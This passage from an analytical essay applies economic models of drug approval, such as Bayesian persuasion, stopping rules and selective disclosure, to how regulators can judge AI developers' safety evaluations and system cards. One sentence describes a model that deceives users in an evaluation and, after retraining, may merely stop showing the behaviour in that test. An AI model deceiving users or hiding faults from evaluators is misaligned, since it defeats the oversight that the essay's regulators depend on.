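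All this assumes that everyone sees the test results. Guerreiro and colleagues say that extracting hidden information from the developer is not the central problem in their setting. If a developer can withhold a failed test, approval will work less well than their model predicts.

### Reputation, fear and rivals

A developer's reputation with the regulator can fill some of the gaps in liability. Carpenter and Ezell observe that drug companies make more money from new products than from old ones, so even a profitable company depends on future approvals and has good reason to behave well with the FDA. AI developers depend even more on their next model, since they replace models within months.

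Reputation deters a developer from hiding a failed test only if the regulator might discover it. For the model that passed two tests and failed one, hiding the failure is worth 1 unit to the developer when there is no liability. If the regulator discovers one in ten hidden failures, the developer has reason to disclose only if it expects to lose more than 10 units on later approvals when caught. With a liability of 2, hiding the failure is worth only 0.32 units, so an expected loss of just over 3 units when caught is enough. Reputation and liability therefore work better together than either does alone.

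A developer may also fear a disaster itself, because its staff and owners would suffer from it or would hate to have caused it. That fear works like liability in the formula, except that bankruptcy does not cap it. But it depends on what rivals are doing. Suppose a developer would mind causing a disaster as much as a fine of 2 units, but thinks there is a 75% chance that a competitor will cause the same disaster anyway. Its own release then adds only 0.5 units of expected regret to the bad outcome, less than the 1 unit it earns, so its standard falls from 0.5 back to 0. The competitor would not change a fine for the developer's own unsafe release.

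Competition also makes each week of testing commercially riskier, because a rival may win customers in the meantime. It may also make developers less useful sources of information for regulators. In a 2024 model by Callander and Li, as summarised by Guerreiro and colleagues, an established company shares some of the regulator's interest in the status quo and wants only innovations that improve on it. A new entrant has nothing to lose and pushes for approval whenever it would profit. More competition therefore leaves the regulator with less reliable information, and the regulator approves fewer beneficial innovations. Established AI companies may not be much more reliable than new entrants, because a company whose AI model will be obsolete in a few months has little reason to defend the status quo.

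### Regulators who fear blame

The regulator described so far weighs gains and losses to the public, but real officials also worry about criticism. The economist Milton Friedman argued that they fear only false approvals, which produce victims whom journalists and Congress can find. People who die because the regulator wrongly refused a drug seldom know that it could have saved them. In *Judged in Hindsight*, Malladi (2020) repeats a story from Henry Miller, a former FDA scientist whose team was ready to recommend approving a new insulin after four months. Miller's supervisor objected that if anything went wrong, "people will say we rushed it, and we'll be toast."

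Carpenter has replied that false rejections are now much easier to see, because patient groups, partly funded by drug companies, campaign for faster approval. Malladi builds on that view with a model in which the regulator considers a range of possible outcomes without assigning them prior probabilities. The regulator expects the truth to come out eventually whatever it decides, and expects critics to then compare its decision with the best one in hindsight. It therefore chooses the policy that minimizes its worst possible error.

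With the payoffs from the running example, such a regulator would approve partially. Letting the developer into a share *y* of the market produces an error of 4*y* if the model proves unsafe and 1 − *y* if it proves safe. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at *y* = 0.2. The regulator would therefore open a fifth of the market, or impose a delay with the same effect, even if it expected to learn nothing in the meantime. If nobody ever blamed it for false rejections, it would choose *y* = 0, as Friedman would have predicted.

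Malladi then lets the company run costly trials, hide the failures and report the successes. In the running example, a safe model needs 1.1 attempts on average for each pass and an unsafe one needs 3.3, so passes are cheaper for a safe model. But they are also cheaper for any company with low testing costs, and a company with a large market can afford more of them. The regulator therefore can't be sure whether many successes reflect a safe product, low testing costs or a large market. It gives more approval for more successes, and if critics also blame it for the costs it imposes on companies, it may grant a little approval for no evidence and withhold full approval whatever the company shows. AI evaluations are cheap compared with clinical trials, so an AI regulator can probably learn even less from a long list of passes.

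There is some evidence that medical regulators have been too cautious. Stern (2016), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first medical device of its kind spent 34% (7.2 months) longer in approval than later ones, although earlier studies had found that pioneering drugs had an advantage. The extra time may be sensible for an unfamiliar product. Chandra, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation*, provide stronger evidence of excessive caution. They found that an FDA programme for promising drugs shortened clinical development by 23% with no effect on the drugs' later safety. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, found that when the FDA relaxed its rules for certain types of device, the number and quality of new devices of those types rose relative to other types.

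These studies are hard to apply to AI. They measure harms common enough to appear in records of ordinary use, and a rare catastrophe could be missing from such records for years. Malladi also assumes that the truth about a product becomes known even if the regulator refuses it, which is doubtful for AI. A drug refused in one country may be sold in another, where doctors can see how it performs. If a regulator blocked an AI model everywhere, critics might never learn whether it had been safe, and the regulator would have little to fear from wrongly rejecting it. But AI developers are rich and can complain loudly about lost business, and governments worry about falling behind China. That pressure could easily make an AI regulator less cautious than the FDA.

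## When does a developer stop testing if the regulator sees every result?

If the regulator sees every test result as it arrives, the developer can't report a pass and withhold a failure. But the developer still chooses the test and when to stop, and it benefits considerably from both choices.

### The test a developer would design

In an example from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor wants a conviction and a judge wants to get the case right. Both start out thinking there is a 0.3 probability that the defendant is guilty, and the judge will convict only if that rises to at least 0.5. The prosecutor decides whom to question and which forensic tests to order, but the law makes him report everything he finds. The example shows how much he can gain just by choosing the investigation. A fully accurate investigation would get him convictions in 30% of cases. The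 best investigation for him implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones, and it gets him convictions in 60%. The judge knows how the investigation works, and she still convicts because a defendant it implicates is guilty with a probability of exactly one half, which meets her threshold.

The developer in the running example can do the same. The prior is 0.6 and the regulator's standard is 0.8. Suppose the test passes every safe model and a share *x* of the unsafe ones, so that a pass raises the probability of safety to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4*x*). The developer wants the largest *x* that keeps this probability at 0.8 or above, which is 0.375. Of 100 models, all 60 safe ones and 15 of the 40 unsafe ones then pass. The regulator approves 75% of models although only 60% are safe. It gains 60 − 4 × 15 = 0 units, the same as if it had refused them all, whereas a perfect test would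 have given it 60.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the best test for the party seeking approval generally leaves the regulator certain, after a refusal, that the model is unsafe. Any remaining doubt would mean the developer had wasted a chance of approval. After an approval, the regulator is generally left exactly indifferent between approving and refusing, because any extra confidence would mean the developer could have designed the test to pass a few more unsafe models.

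A weak evaluation of dangerous abilities works roughly this way. A model that lacks an ability can't display it, so the safe models pass, and some capable models also pass because the testers didn't draw the ability out. In the earlier example, half-hearted elicitation helped the developer because the regulator didn't know about it. Here the regulator knows exactly how weak the test is and still approves the model, because a pass is just enough evidence to justify approval. Requiring developers to describe their methods would therefore not remove their advantage. The regulator would have to insist on a stronger test, or on more evidence than it strictly needs.

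### Stopping while ahead

Few developers could build a test to such a precise specification. In 2007 Brocas and Carrillo studied a party that can only decide when to stop producing public evidence. The evidence in their model is a series of signals, each as likely to be correct when the truth is good as when it is bad.

Suppose a small evaluation gives the right verdict two times out of three, for safe and unsafe models alike. Each pass then doubles the odds that the model is safe, and each fail halves them. The odds start at 3 to 2 and the regulator requires at least 4 to 1 for approval, so the developer needs two more passes than fails, which takes the odds to 6 to 1. If testing is free, the developer keeps testing until it has them. Every safe model eventually reaches that point, and so does one unsafe model in four. Although the regulator sees every result, it approves 70 models out of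 100, including 10 unsafe ones.

The developer gains because it stops when the evidence looks good and continues when it looks bad. The regulator is still 20 units ahead here, but only because the tests are coarse and move the odds well past the 4 to 1 standard. With many small tests, the developer could stop almost exactly at that standard and get close to the 75% approval rate of the ideal test.

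In *Best Garbling is No Garbling*, Urgun and Whitmeyer (2026) find that, for a broad class of reporting policies, a developer that dislikes delay does best to leave the results fully visible and influence the regulator only by choosing when to stop testing. If the developer blurs the results by adding noise or reporting them late, the regulator learns more slowly, so the developer waits longer for the same chance of approval.

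### Two limits and two parties

Real tests cost money and take time, so a developer with bad results will give up at some point. In 1945, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out a rule for someone who both pays for the tests and decides whether to approve the product. That person should keep testing while the probability that the product is good lies between a lower limit *s* and an upper limit *S*, approve the product when the probability reaches *S*, and reject it when the probability falls to *s*.

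Henry and Ottaviani split this decision maker in two. The developer pays for the tests and can give up whenever it likes, so it controls the lower limit. The regulator pays nothing, and its approval rule determines the upper limit. Evidence arrives continuously, as a noisy line that drifts upwards if the product is good and downwards if it is bad. The developer's expected payoff is

Ψ × *v* − (1 − Ψ − ψ) × *c*/*r*

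where *v* is the value of approval to the developer, *c* is the cost of testing per unit of time, and *r* is the rate at which the developer discounts the future. Ψ is the chance of reaching the upper limit first and ψ is the chance of reaching the lower limit first, each scaled down to allow for the delay. Testing for ever would cost *c*/*r* in today's money, and the bracket is the share of that cost the developer actually pays before it stops.

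Without discounting, Ψ is simply the chance of reaching the upper limit first. It follows from the rule that the regulator's belief can't rise on average. If testing ends at *S* with probability *p* and at *s* otherwise, then *pS* + (1 − *p*)*s* must equal the starting belief *q*, so

*p* = (*q* − *s*)/(*S* − *s*).

If the prior probability that a model is safe is 0.6, limits of 0.2 and 0.8 give a two-thirds chance of approval. A fifth of the approved models are unsafe and a fifth of the rejected ones are safe, so the process approves 33% of all unsafe models and rejects 11% of all safe ones. With limits of 0.3 and 0.9, the chance of approval falls to one half, and the process approves 12.5% of unsafe models and rejects 25% of safe ones. The lower limits here are illustrative, not derived from the theoretical model, but Henry and Ottaviani prove that the lower limit rises with the upper one.

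A developer with poor results so far has to decide whether another round of testing is worth the cost. A higher standard makes it less likely that further testing will produce enough evidence to meet it, so the developer stops earlier, when the model still has a fair chance of being safe. The stopping point depends on the standard and the costs. Henry and Ottaviani show in their appendix that it doesn't depend on the current evidence, so a developer can set it before the first test.

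### How much the regulator can demand

The upper limit depends on the regulator's powers. If the developer can ask for approval only once and the regulator has to answer yes or no, the developer stops as soon as the probability reaches 0.8, because more testing could only hurt the developer. As the costs of testing and delay approach zero, the developer's lower limit also approaches zero, and the approval rate again approaches 75%. Henry and Ottaviani call this regime "informer authority". The name is slightly misleading, since the developer decides when testing ends but the regulator can still say no.

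A regulator that can keep asking the developer for more evidence will require more than 0.8 before it approves. Approval at 0.8 is worth nothing to the regulator, so it can wait for another result without losing anything and may avoid a mistake. Its only reason to stop asking is that more testing delays a good product. The developer expects these demands and gives up sooner. If the regulator didn't mind delay at all, a developer whose model started at 0.6 wouldn't begin testing.

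The regulator can avoid some of this damage by fixing a standard in advance and keeping to it. Setting the standard slightly below the one it would otherwise hold out for does the regulator almost no harm, because the higher standard was already its best choice given when the developer gives up. The reduction also persuades the developer to keep testing through more bad results, which clearly benefits the regulator. The best fixed standard is therefore more lenient, though still above 0.8, and both sides prefer it to open-ended demands. But the promise is hard to keep, because once the evidence reaches the agreed level, the regulator would like to ask for one more test.

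Henry and Ottaviani match these regimes to periods of American drug law. In the early 20th century, doctors decided whether to use a drug based on the evidence the company had chosen to gather. A council of the American Medical Association helped by screening drugs, but it couldn't demand more research. In 1938, after a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed some 106 people, Congress passed a law, and as a result officials could ask for more research. Amendments in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, let the FDA set standards before trials began.

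China sets its pass marks for chatbots in advance. California and the European Union have no veto before release, so customers decide whether to use a model, much as doctors decided whether to use a drug in the early drug regime. But doctors cared about the patients who would take the drug, while a company buying an AI model has little reason to worry that others might use it to make a weapon. Customers will therefore demand much less evidence of safety than doctors did.

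### What testing costs do to the ranking

If testing were free and nobody minded waiting, the regulator should set the standard at certainty. The developer would then test until the truth was known, so there would be no errors. In the running example, the developer and regulator would together gain 120 units per 100 models, compared with 75 if the developer could stop at 0.8.

Much of this no longer holds once testing costs are included. Henry and Ottaviani prove that a developer that pays for its own tests gives up too early in all three regimes, because it ignores what the public would gain if a product that looks bad turned out to be good. Stricter regimes make this worse. They also prove that if testing is expensive enough, even a developer that stops at the regulator's minimum has tested too long, because the savings from earlier approval would outweigh the harm from the extra errors.

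A numerical solution shows how large these effects can be. Assume no discounting, and let testing cost just enough that 0.2 really is the developer's best lower limit against a standard of 0.8. (It then spends about 0.19 units on tests per model, and earns 1 unit from each approval.) Urgun and Whitmeyer give a formula for the average length of testing, and with it one can work out when the developer would give up under stricter standards. The results per 100 models are:

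| Standard | Developer gives up at | Unsafe models approved | Safe models rejected | Developer's gain after test costs | Regulator's gain | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 47.5 | 0 | 47.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.28 | 5.2 | 13.3 | 25.4 | 25.9 | 51.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.36 | 2.0 | 21.1 | 12.8 | 30.7 | 43.5 |

A regulator that considered only its own gain would fix the standard at about 0.95, and the combined gain would be smaller than if it had let the developer stop at 0.8. If testing cost twice as much, the combined gain would be about 32 units at a standard of 0.8 and 22 at 0.9, and at 0.95 the developer wouldn't test at all. This is the argument for leaving authority with the developer. Henry and Ottaviani prove that when testing costs more than a certain amount, the single-request regime is better than a standard the regulator fixes for its own gain. With enough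 impatience, it is better whatever testing costs.

The argument depends on counting a unit of the developer's profit as equal to a unit of public benefit. It also assumes that a delay for testing is a loss to society. That is reasonable for the only treatment for a disease, but less so for an AI model with close rivals. If customers use a competitor's model during the delay, the competitor gains much of what the developer loses.

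The regulator in the table ignores the developer's profits and the cost of the tests. A broader regulator that counted them would have a standard of 0.6, the combined figure from the earlier payoff table. Faced with a single request, it would approve the untested model at once, for a combined gain of zero. Society does better in this case with the narrower, stricter regulator, because the developer has to test to get its approval. Henry and Ottaviani show that this can happen more generally, but not if the broader regulator can fix its standard in advance. That regulator might even set a very high standard to stop a well-paid developer from wasting resources on a hopeless product. Henry and Ottaviani compare this to the FDA's power to stop trials on people before they start. In 2013 the FDA received 1,410 applications to begin such trials and put 8.9% on hold, though about half of those eventually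 went ahead.

### Does a stricter standard mean less testing?

A stricter standard reduces testing for models that do badly and increases it for models that do well. In the example, the average amount of testing is 38% higher at a standard of 0.9 than at 0.8, and 47% higher at 0.95. It then falls, and above about 0.99 the developer doesn't start testing.

This is a problem for anyone worried about catastrophes. A regulator that thought an unsafe release did 99 times as much harm as a safe release did good would have a standard of 0.99. At the costs in the table, it would get about a quarter of the testing that a standard of 0.8 produces and would approve fewer than 5% of models. It might be content with that, since it would rarely make a serious mistake. But it would learn little about the models it refused, and a developer that can't expect approval has a strong reason to lobby against the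 regulator or release its models elsewhere.

Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, find a similar effect on the decision to start testing. In their model, a drug company has a private view of how good its drug is and chooses the size of its trial before the trial begins. The regulator approves the drug if the p-value is low enough, meaning that results this good would be unlikely from a drug no better than the existing treatment. Lowering the p-value threshold first deters the companies least confident in their drugs, which is useful. But it can also keep out drugs that are better than the existing treatment, especially when expected sales are small compared with the cost of a trial. Hossain and colleagues checked the model against data for three categories of drug and found that the usual threshold of 0.05 fits typical revenues in those categories fairly well.

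The same sorting would happen among AI developers only if they had a good idea of how safe their models were before testing them. An overconfident developer would take part under almost any standard and would keep testing longer after bad results.

### A standard that loosens after bad news

The standards in the table stay the same whatever the tests show. *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms* (McClellan, 2022) proves that a regulator can do better by lowering the standard when the developer is about to quit. Suppose the standard is 0.9 and bad results have lowered the probability of safety to 0.28. If the developer quits, the regulator gets nothing. If the regulator instead lowers the standard to 0.85, the developer keeps testing, and an approval at 0.85 is still worth 0.25 units to the regulator.

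McClellan's best rule keeps the standard constant until the developer is about to quit. After that, each time the evidence reaches a new low, the regulator lowers the standard just enough to keep the developer testing. It never raises the standard again, even if results improve. Once the evidence is so bad that further concessions aren't worth making, the regulator lets the developer stop.

McClellan's rule lowers the standard after poor results, which makes a product approved after long testing less likely to be good than one approved quickly. Under a fixed standard, the two are equally likely to be good. Yet regulators do something similar to McClellan's rule whenever they let a company run a second trial after a failed one. If both trials have the same pass mark, the company needs less favourable evidence overall, because the failed trial has already weakened the evidence for the product.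 McClellan also cites the FDA's 2018 decision to drop one of its criteria for successful trials of Alzheimer's drugs, after repeated failures had discouraged companies from investing in such drugs.

If the developer knows more than the regulator at the start, the best rule can include a fast track. A developer that claims to be confident faces a low standard at first, but the standard jumps if its results fall to a set level. A bluffing developer expects to reach that level more often than an honest one, which discourages bluffing. The FDA's expedited programmes, which began in 1988, similarly ask for less evidence and can remove a drug whose results disappoint. A developer that has to pay for its tests is also less inclined to exaggerate, so the regulator can sometimes gain from higher testing costs.

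An AI regulator would have less use for the loosening standard. When a drug company quits, it abandons the molecule, and the public may lose a good drug. An AI developer with a failing model can retrain it or add safeguards and apply again, so the regulator loses less by letting the model fail. Even for drugs, the case for the single-request regime survives McClellan's rule when testing is expensive. Henry and Ottaviani point out that the regulator would never lower the standard below its own minimum (0.8 in the example), and that even this minimum is stricter than is best for society when testing costs are high.

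A regulator could also keep its standard and help pay for the tests. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) models a company that runs trials one after another and can quit after any of them. The regulator refunds part of the total cost if it approves the product. Approval requires a fixed amount of accumulated evidence, which the regulator measures with e-values so that the risk of approving an ineffective product stays under a set ceiling however often the company looks at the data. In simulations based on antibiotic development, this scheme raised the benefit to society by more than 35% compared with a conventional single trial. It would probably do less for AI, because a leading developer can already afford its evaluations and a refund wouldn't make up for the weeks they take.

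### How well the assumptions fit AI

All these models of stopping assume that the developer can learn the truth if it tests for long enough. That is roughly right for a drug trial, where each new patient provides new evidence. Running the same AI benchmark a thousand times gives a very precise score, but it doesn't show whether the score has much to do with danger. In the original worked example, one pass raised the probability of safety to 0.82. If later runs repeat the first run's mistakes, any number of further passes would leave it at 0.82, and the developer would need a different kind of test to reach 0.9.

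Henry and Ottaviani's developer has one kind of test and chooses only whether to keep running it. An AI developer can switch between evaluations and decide how much effort to put into each, which gives it some of the freedom of Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor. A regulator that set a demanding standard but let the developer choose the tests would therefore solve only part of its problem.

Wald's limits and McClellan's rule also assume that the product is either good or bad and stays the same throughout testing, but AI developers change their models between tests, often because of what a test has found. Suppose that a model deceives its users in an evaluation and the developer retrains it to remove the behaviour. The old results no longer describe the current model, and if it passes the next test, the developer may have removed the fault or the model may only have stopped showing it in that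 test. For a long series of tests on successive versions, the regulator would need some way to decide how much weight to give results from earlier versions.

Regulators don't usually announce a probability of safety at which they will approve. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) notes that a drug regulator applies a statistical test fixed before the trial. This test controls the rate of false approvals, and its result needn't match the decision someone would reach by updating probabilities. China's 90% pass mark is an even simpler rule of this kind. The developer then aims for the required score, and the regulator's belief about the model may not affect approval.

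The most important assumption is that the regulator sees every result. Registration more or less ensures this for drug trials, but McClellan notes that companies don't preregister their animal studies, and most AI evaluations resemble those studies. Felgenhauer and Xu (2020) point out in *The Face Value of Arguments with and without Manipulation* that a stricter standard may also encourage manipulation when results are private.

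Developers may disclose private test results even when no rule requires it. *Persuading while Learning* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2024) studies a seller that learns about its product in private and decides how much to reveal along the way. If its information evolves as a simple random walk and it is impatient enough, its best policy is to reveal everything until customers adopt the product. AI developers are impatient, but the seller in this model commits to its policy before it knows any results, and a developer that has just seen a bad result would be tempted to change its policy. When nobody can commit in advance, the outcome is hard to predict. In the model in *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (2020), evidence takes time to produce and absorb, and when the costs are small, the outcome can be anything from the persuader's ideal result to full disclosure.

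Urgun and Whitmeyer also describe a case in which blurring the evidence does help the sender. A sender with a deadline stays silent while the evidence comes in, then quickly communicates only whether it was favourable on balance. Because strongly and weakly favourable evidence produce the same announcement, the strong cases make the weak ones more credible, and the sender persuades more often than it would by showing all the evidence as it arrived. Developers do something similar with system cards when they test for weeks and then report only that the model met the required thresholds. To prevent this, the regulator would have to see the results during testing, or at least the full scores afterwards.

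Henry and Ottaviani's model assumes that approval is irreversible. If the regulator can withdraw approval, as in the liability model of Henry and colleagues, it can approve on weaker evidence and learn more once the product is in use. An AI model that anyone can download can't be recalled, so the regulator has good reason to demand more evidence before approving it, even though some developers will then give up early.

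## What can a developer gain by testing in private?

In the models of stopping, the regulator sees every result. Under hidden testing, it learns of a test only if the developer reports it, so the developer can keep quiet about results it dislikes. The developer gains a great deal from this when the regulator is trusting. With a wary regulator, though, it can end up worse off than if it had tested in public, because it can't prove that it has shown every result.

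### Why silence can give a developer away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately described a process, now called unravelling, that might make it pointless to hide verifiable evidence. Suppose everyone knows that each developer has run an evaluation that gives a safety score from 1 to 5, with each score equally common. If the regulator treated silence as an average score of 3, developers with a 4 or a 5 would publish. The silent ones would then average 2, so developers with a 3 would publish too. That would lower the average among the silent to 1.5, so developers with a 2 would also publish. Only developers with a 1 would stay silent, and the regulator could infer their score.

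In the running example, if the regulator knows that the developer ran the test once and the developer shows nothing, the regulator concludes that the model failed and puts the probability that it is safe at 0.18. If the regulator knows of two tests and is shown only one result, a pass, it concludes that the model failed the other test and puts the probability at 0.39. The developer gains nothing by withholding the failure, even though no rule requires it to publish.

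The California developer's framework names three biological tests. If its system card reports only two, a regulator can treat the missing result as a failure, or at least as one the developer preferred not to show. But if the developer's staff also ran seven tests that the framework doesn't mention, the regulator can't tell from the card that those results are missing, so unravelling doesn't start for them.

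### Developers with nothing to show

*Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure* (Shishkin, 2022) points out that Grossman and Milgrom's argument works only if a developer can prove any true claim. But a developer with no results usually can't prove that it has none. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that when companies can't prove they have no news, a company with bad news can pretend to have none.

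Testing in private matters most when the regulator leans towards approval. Suppose the regulator starts with a 90% expectation that any model is safe, which is enough to approve it without a test, and half of all developers have run the test. Out of 100 models, 50 are untested, and 45 of those are safe. Of the 50 tested models, 42 pass and 8 fail, and the developers of the 8 don't report their results. The regulator can't tell those 8 models from the 50 untested ones. Because 85% of the 58 are safe, it approves them all. If it had seen the failures, it would have estimated that each of the 8 models had a 56% chance of being safe, and refused them.

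Hiding a bad result stops working when testing is common. Once more than about 72% of developers have run the test, the average model from a silent developer falls below the standard of 0.8. The regulator then refuses every silent developer, including those that had no result to show.

Any other innocent reason for silence gives the same cover, such as the security risk of publishing details of a biological weapons test.

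Shishkin asks what test a developer would design if it could hide the result. The product's quality can be any number between 0 and 1. The test gives the developer proof of the result with some probability, which Shishkin calls reliability. The developer then either shows the proof or pretends to have none. If reliability is low, the developer does best with a pass/fail test, which reveals only whether quality is above some bar. If reliability is high, it does best with a test that gives all the best products one score, all the worst products another, and the products in between their exact scores. The developer has no use for detail about bad products because it would never publish those results.

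The height of the bar depends on whether the regulator can see which test the developer chose when no result follows. If it can, the developer raises the bar as reliability improves. A developer that chooses in private lowers it. A regulator that thinks almost every test yields a result treats silence harshly, and the developer then wants an easier test that will give it something to show. (The privately chosen bar is still the higher of the two, but the gap narrows as reliability improves.)

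When a developer reports in a system card only that a model met its thresholds, it may have chosen a test that never produced detailed scores, rather than withheld them. Shishkin assumes that a developer that publishes a result must also reveal the test behind it, so the regulator knows how hard the test was to pass. The regulator can't tell this from a system card that omits the pass mark.

### The best of three tests

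A developer that can choose among several results can mislead a regulator much more. Suppose it runs the test in the running example three times, with independent errors, and reports a single pass if it gets any. An unsafe model fails one test 70% of the time, so it fails all three 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 34% of the time. The developer can therefore report a pass for 66% of unsafe models and 99.9% of safe ones. A regulator that believes there was only one test puts the probability that the model is safe at 0.82 and approves it. The true probability is about 0.695, well below the regulator's standard.

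The table shows the outcomes per 100 models, at the original prior of 0.6, if the regulator still believes there was only one test.

| Tests run | Models approved | Unsafe models approved | True probability that an approved model is safe | Regulator's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 12 | 0.82 | 6 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 0.74 | −22 |
| 3 | 86 | 26 | 0.695 | −45 |
| 5 | 93 | 33 | 0.64 | −73 |
| 10 | 99 | 39 | 0.61 | −95 |

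The best test the developer could design in public got it approval 75% of the time, and running two hidden tests gets it approval more often than that. When the developer runs ten, a pass barely changes the probability that the system is safe.

The developer gains only while the regulator believes that the test it sees is the only one. A regulator that suspects even one extra test should refuse a model with a single pass, which cuts the developer's approval rate from 86% to zero. An honest developer that ran the test once and passed would also be refused, because it can't show that there were no other tests. If the regulator knew that there had been exactly three tests, unravelling would resume. A developer with three passes would show all of them, so showing only one would imply two failures and a probability of safety of only 0.08.

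A developer probably gains less from repeating an identical AI evaluation than the table suggests, because the runs share many errors. But the developer can also change the prompts, the scoring rule or the model version, and each change gives it another chance to pass.

A developer that can also test in private may not get the full benefit of announcing a test in advance. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) study a sender that publicly commits to one experiment and can then run more in private, revealing whichever results it likes. Only the sender knows how many more it can run. If the receiver is uncertain enough about that number, and the sender could still profit from selective disclosure after its ideal public experiment, then the sender does not get the full benefit of its commitment in any equilibrium.

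The developer's ideal public test in the running example avoids this problem because every safe model passes it. A failure therefore proves that the model is unsafe, and no later pass can change that. Real evaluations are not that conclusive, so a regulator that has seen a developer run the test it announced should still ask what other tests the developer ran afterwards.

### How many passes should a regulator demand?

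Several passes might be useful evidence even if a single pass is worthless. Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014), in *Strategic Private Experimentation*, work out when a regulator can rely on the number of passes. In their model, the developer pays for each test, sees the result in private and decides whether to continue. It can hide results but not forge them. The regulator sees only what the developer shows and requires a certain number of passes.

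The passes are convincing only if a developer with an unsafe model would often have given up before collecting them. In the running example, an unsafe model needs 3.3 tests on average for each pass. Suppose each test costs 0.1 units and approval is worth 1 unit to the developer. Three passes then cost the developer of an unsafe model 1 unit on average, the same as the value of approval. Even a developer that is nearly certain its model is unsafe has no reason to stop testing. Every developer eventually gets three passes, so the regulator learns nothing from them about whether a model is safe.

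Solving for the developer's best plan under stricter requirements gives these results per 100 models:

| Passes required | Safe models with enough passes | Unsafe models with enough passes | Probability of safety if the regulator ignores hidden failures | True probability of safety | Regulator's gain from approving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 40 | 0.98 | 0.60 | −100 |
| 4 | 59 | 20 | 0.99 | 0.74 | −22 |
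| 5 | 53 | 6 | above 0.99 | 0.90 | 29 |
| 6 | 53 | 4 | above 0.99 | 0.94 | 39 |
| 7 | 52 | 1 | above 0.99 | 0.97 | 46 |

If the regulator requires four passes, the developer gives up only if its first two tests both fail. Once it has one pass, it always continues testing until it has the other three. If the regulator requires five, the developer gives up if it fails the first test, or if it passes the first and then fails the next two. Giving up in these cases is enough to keep out most unsafe models. If the regulator requires eight, the developer doesn't start testing. The regulator can therefore use any requirement from five to seven, and would prefer seven. Felgenhauer and Schulte prove that the workable requirements, if there are any, always form an unbroken range.

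Hidden testing now hurts the developer, which would prefer to test publicly if it knew the regulator was this wary. When it tests in private, the developer wins approval for 60% of its models if it needs five passes and 54% if it needs seven, compared with 75% under its ideal public test. The regulator gains between 29 and 46 units, compared with none under the ideal public test. Felgenhauer and Loerke (2017), in *Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation*, find the same pattern when the sender also designs each test. In every equilibrium for which no other equilibrium is better for both sides, private testing persuades the receiver less often than public testing but gives it better information.

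The number of passes a regulator should demand depends on how much the developer has at stake. Felgenhauer and Schulte give an example in which a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe and a test is right seven times out of eight. If approval is worth four times the cost of a test, the developer gives up after one failure, and a single reported pass raises the probability that the system is safe to 0.875. If approval is worth six times the cost, the developer tries once more after a first failure, and a reported pass raises the probability only to 0.81. At eight times the cost or more, the developer keeps testing until it gets a pass, so reporting one leaves the probability at 0.5. Felgenhauer and Schulte suggest that this is why a small group of environmentalists can be more persuasive than a big firm with the same evidence.

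This is a problem for AI regulators because releasing a leading model is worth far more than an evaluation costs. If a test in the running example cost a thousandth of the value of approval, the regulator would have to ask for more than 300 passes, and if tests were free, no number would be enough. Felgenhauer and Schulte also show that when a regulator can take in only a limited number of results, a developer with enough at stake can't persuade it at all. A long system card full of favourable results should therefore reassure a regulator much less than it seems to.

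A regulator would do better to require a test that is expensive to repeat. If the test in the running example cost 0.45 units, the developer would stop after one failure, because a second attempt would have only a 41% chance of passing. A single pass would again mean 0.82. For AI developers, the main deterrent to repeating a test is probably delay, so one test that takes weeks may be more convincing than many that take an hour.

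The regulator may also learn something from timing, which Felgenhauer and Schulte deliberately leave out of their model. A developer that releases an AI model days after finishing it has little time to repeat a slow test, though it could have run hundreds of quick ones in parallel.

### What does a claim in a system card prove?

Developers also report conclusions, such as that a model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) studies how far a receiver should believe claims like this. In its model, the sender can learn as much as it likes, in private and for free, but can make certain claims only if its evidence is strong enough. This restriction may exist because someone can check the claims, or because the sender fears for its reputation or has legal duties.

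In Escudé's example, the prior probability of good news is 1/4. The sender earns nothing if the receiver's final belief is below 0.4, 1 unit if it is between 0.4 and 0.8, and 3 units if it is 0.8 or more. The sender can stay silent or make a claim available only when its evidence puts the probability of good news at 0.5 or above.

If the receiver could watch the investigation, the sender would choose one that leaves the probability at either 0 or 0.8. It would reach 0.8 in 31% of cases and earn 0.94 units on average. In private, if the receiver took the claim to mean 0.8, the sender would gain by investigating slightly less strictly, so that it ends at 0.79 and can make the same claim more often. It has the same incentive at every level down to 0.5, below which it can't make the claim. The receiver therefore takes the claim to mean exactly 0.5. The sender investigates just thoroughly enough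 to reach 0.5 half the time, and earns 0.5 units.

The sender benefits if it can prove a stronger claim. Suppose it can also make a claim that requires a probability of 0.9. It then chooses an investigation that leaves the probability at either 0 or 0.9, makes the stronger claim in 28% of cases and earns 0.83 units. The receiver also gets better information. When the sender investigates in private, it can't profit from evidence stronger than its claim requires, so how carefully it investigates depends on which claims are acceptable.

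In the running example, a regulator could use this by deciding which statements to accept. A statement that required a probability of safety of only 0.7 would win no approvals. Requiring 0.8 would produce the same outcome as the developer's ideal public test. Requiring 0.95 would lower the approval rate to 63% and give the regulator about 47 units per 100 models. Escudé finds that the receiver does best when the sender can prove only complete certainty, because the sender then learns everything and reveals it. No AI evaluation delivers certainty, and learning takes resources, so a real regulator would have to accept weaker proof.

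The practical rule for reading a system card is to assume the weakest claim that fits each statement's wording. A statement that testers found no evidence of danger can be true even if they barely looked, so on its own it deserves almost no weight. Even its weakest reading is much stronger if the developer also states how many attempts the testers made, which tools they used, and what score would have counted as dangerous.

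But in Escudé's model, the sender's claims depend on everything it knows, including what it hasn't published. In practice, someone has to make a developer's claims reflect its hidden tests, and California's ban on misleading statements does so only if the attorney general learns of those tests.

### When the best results are good evidence

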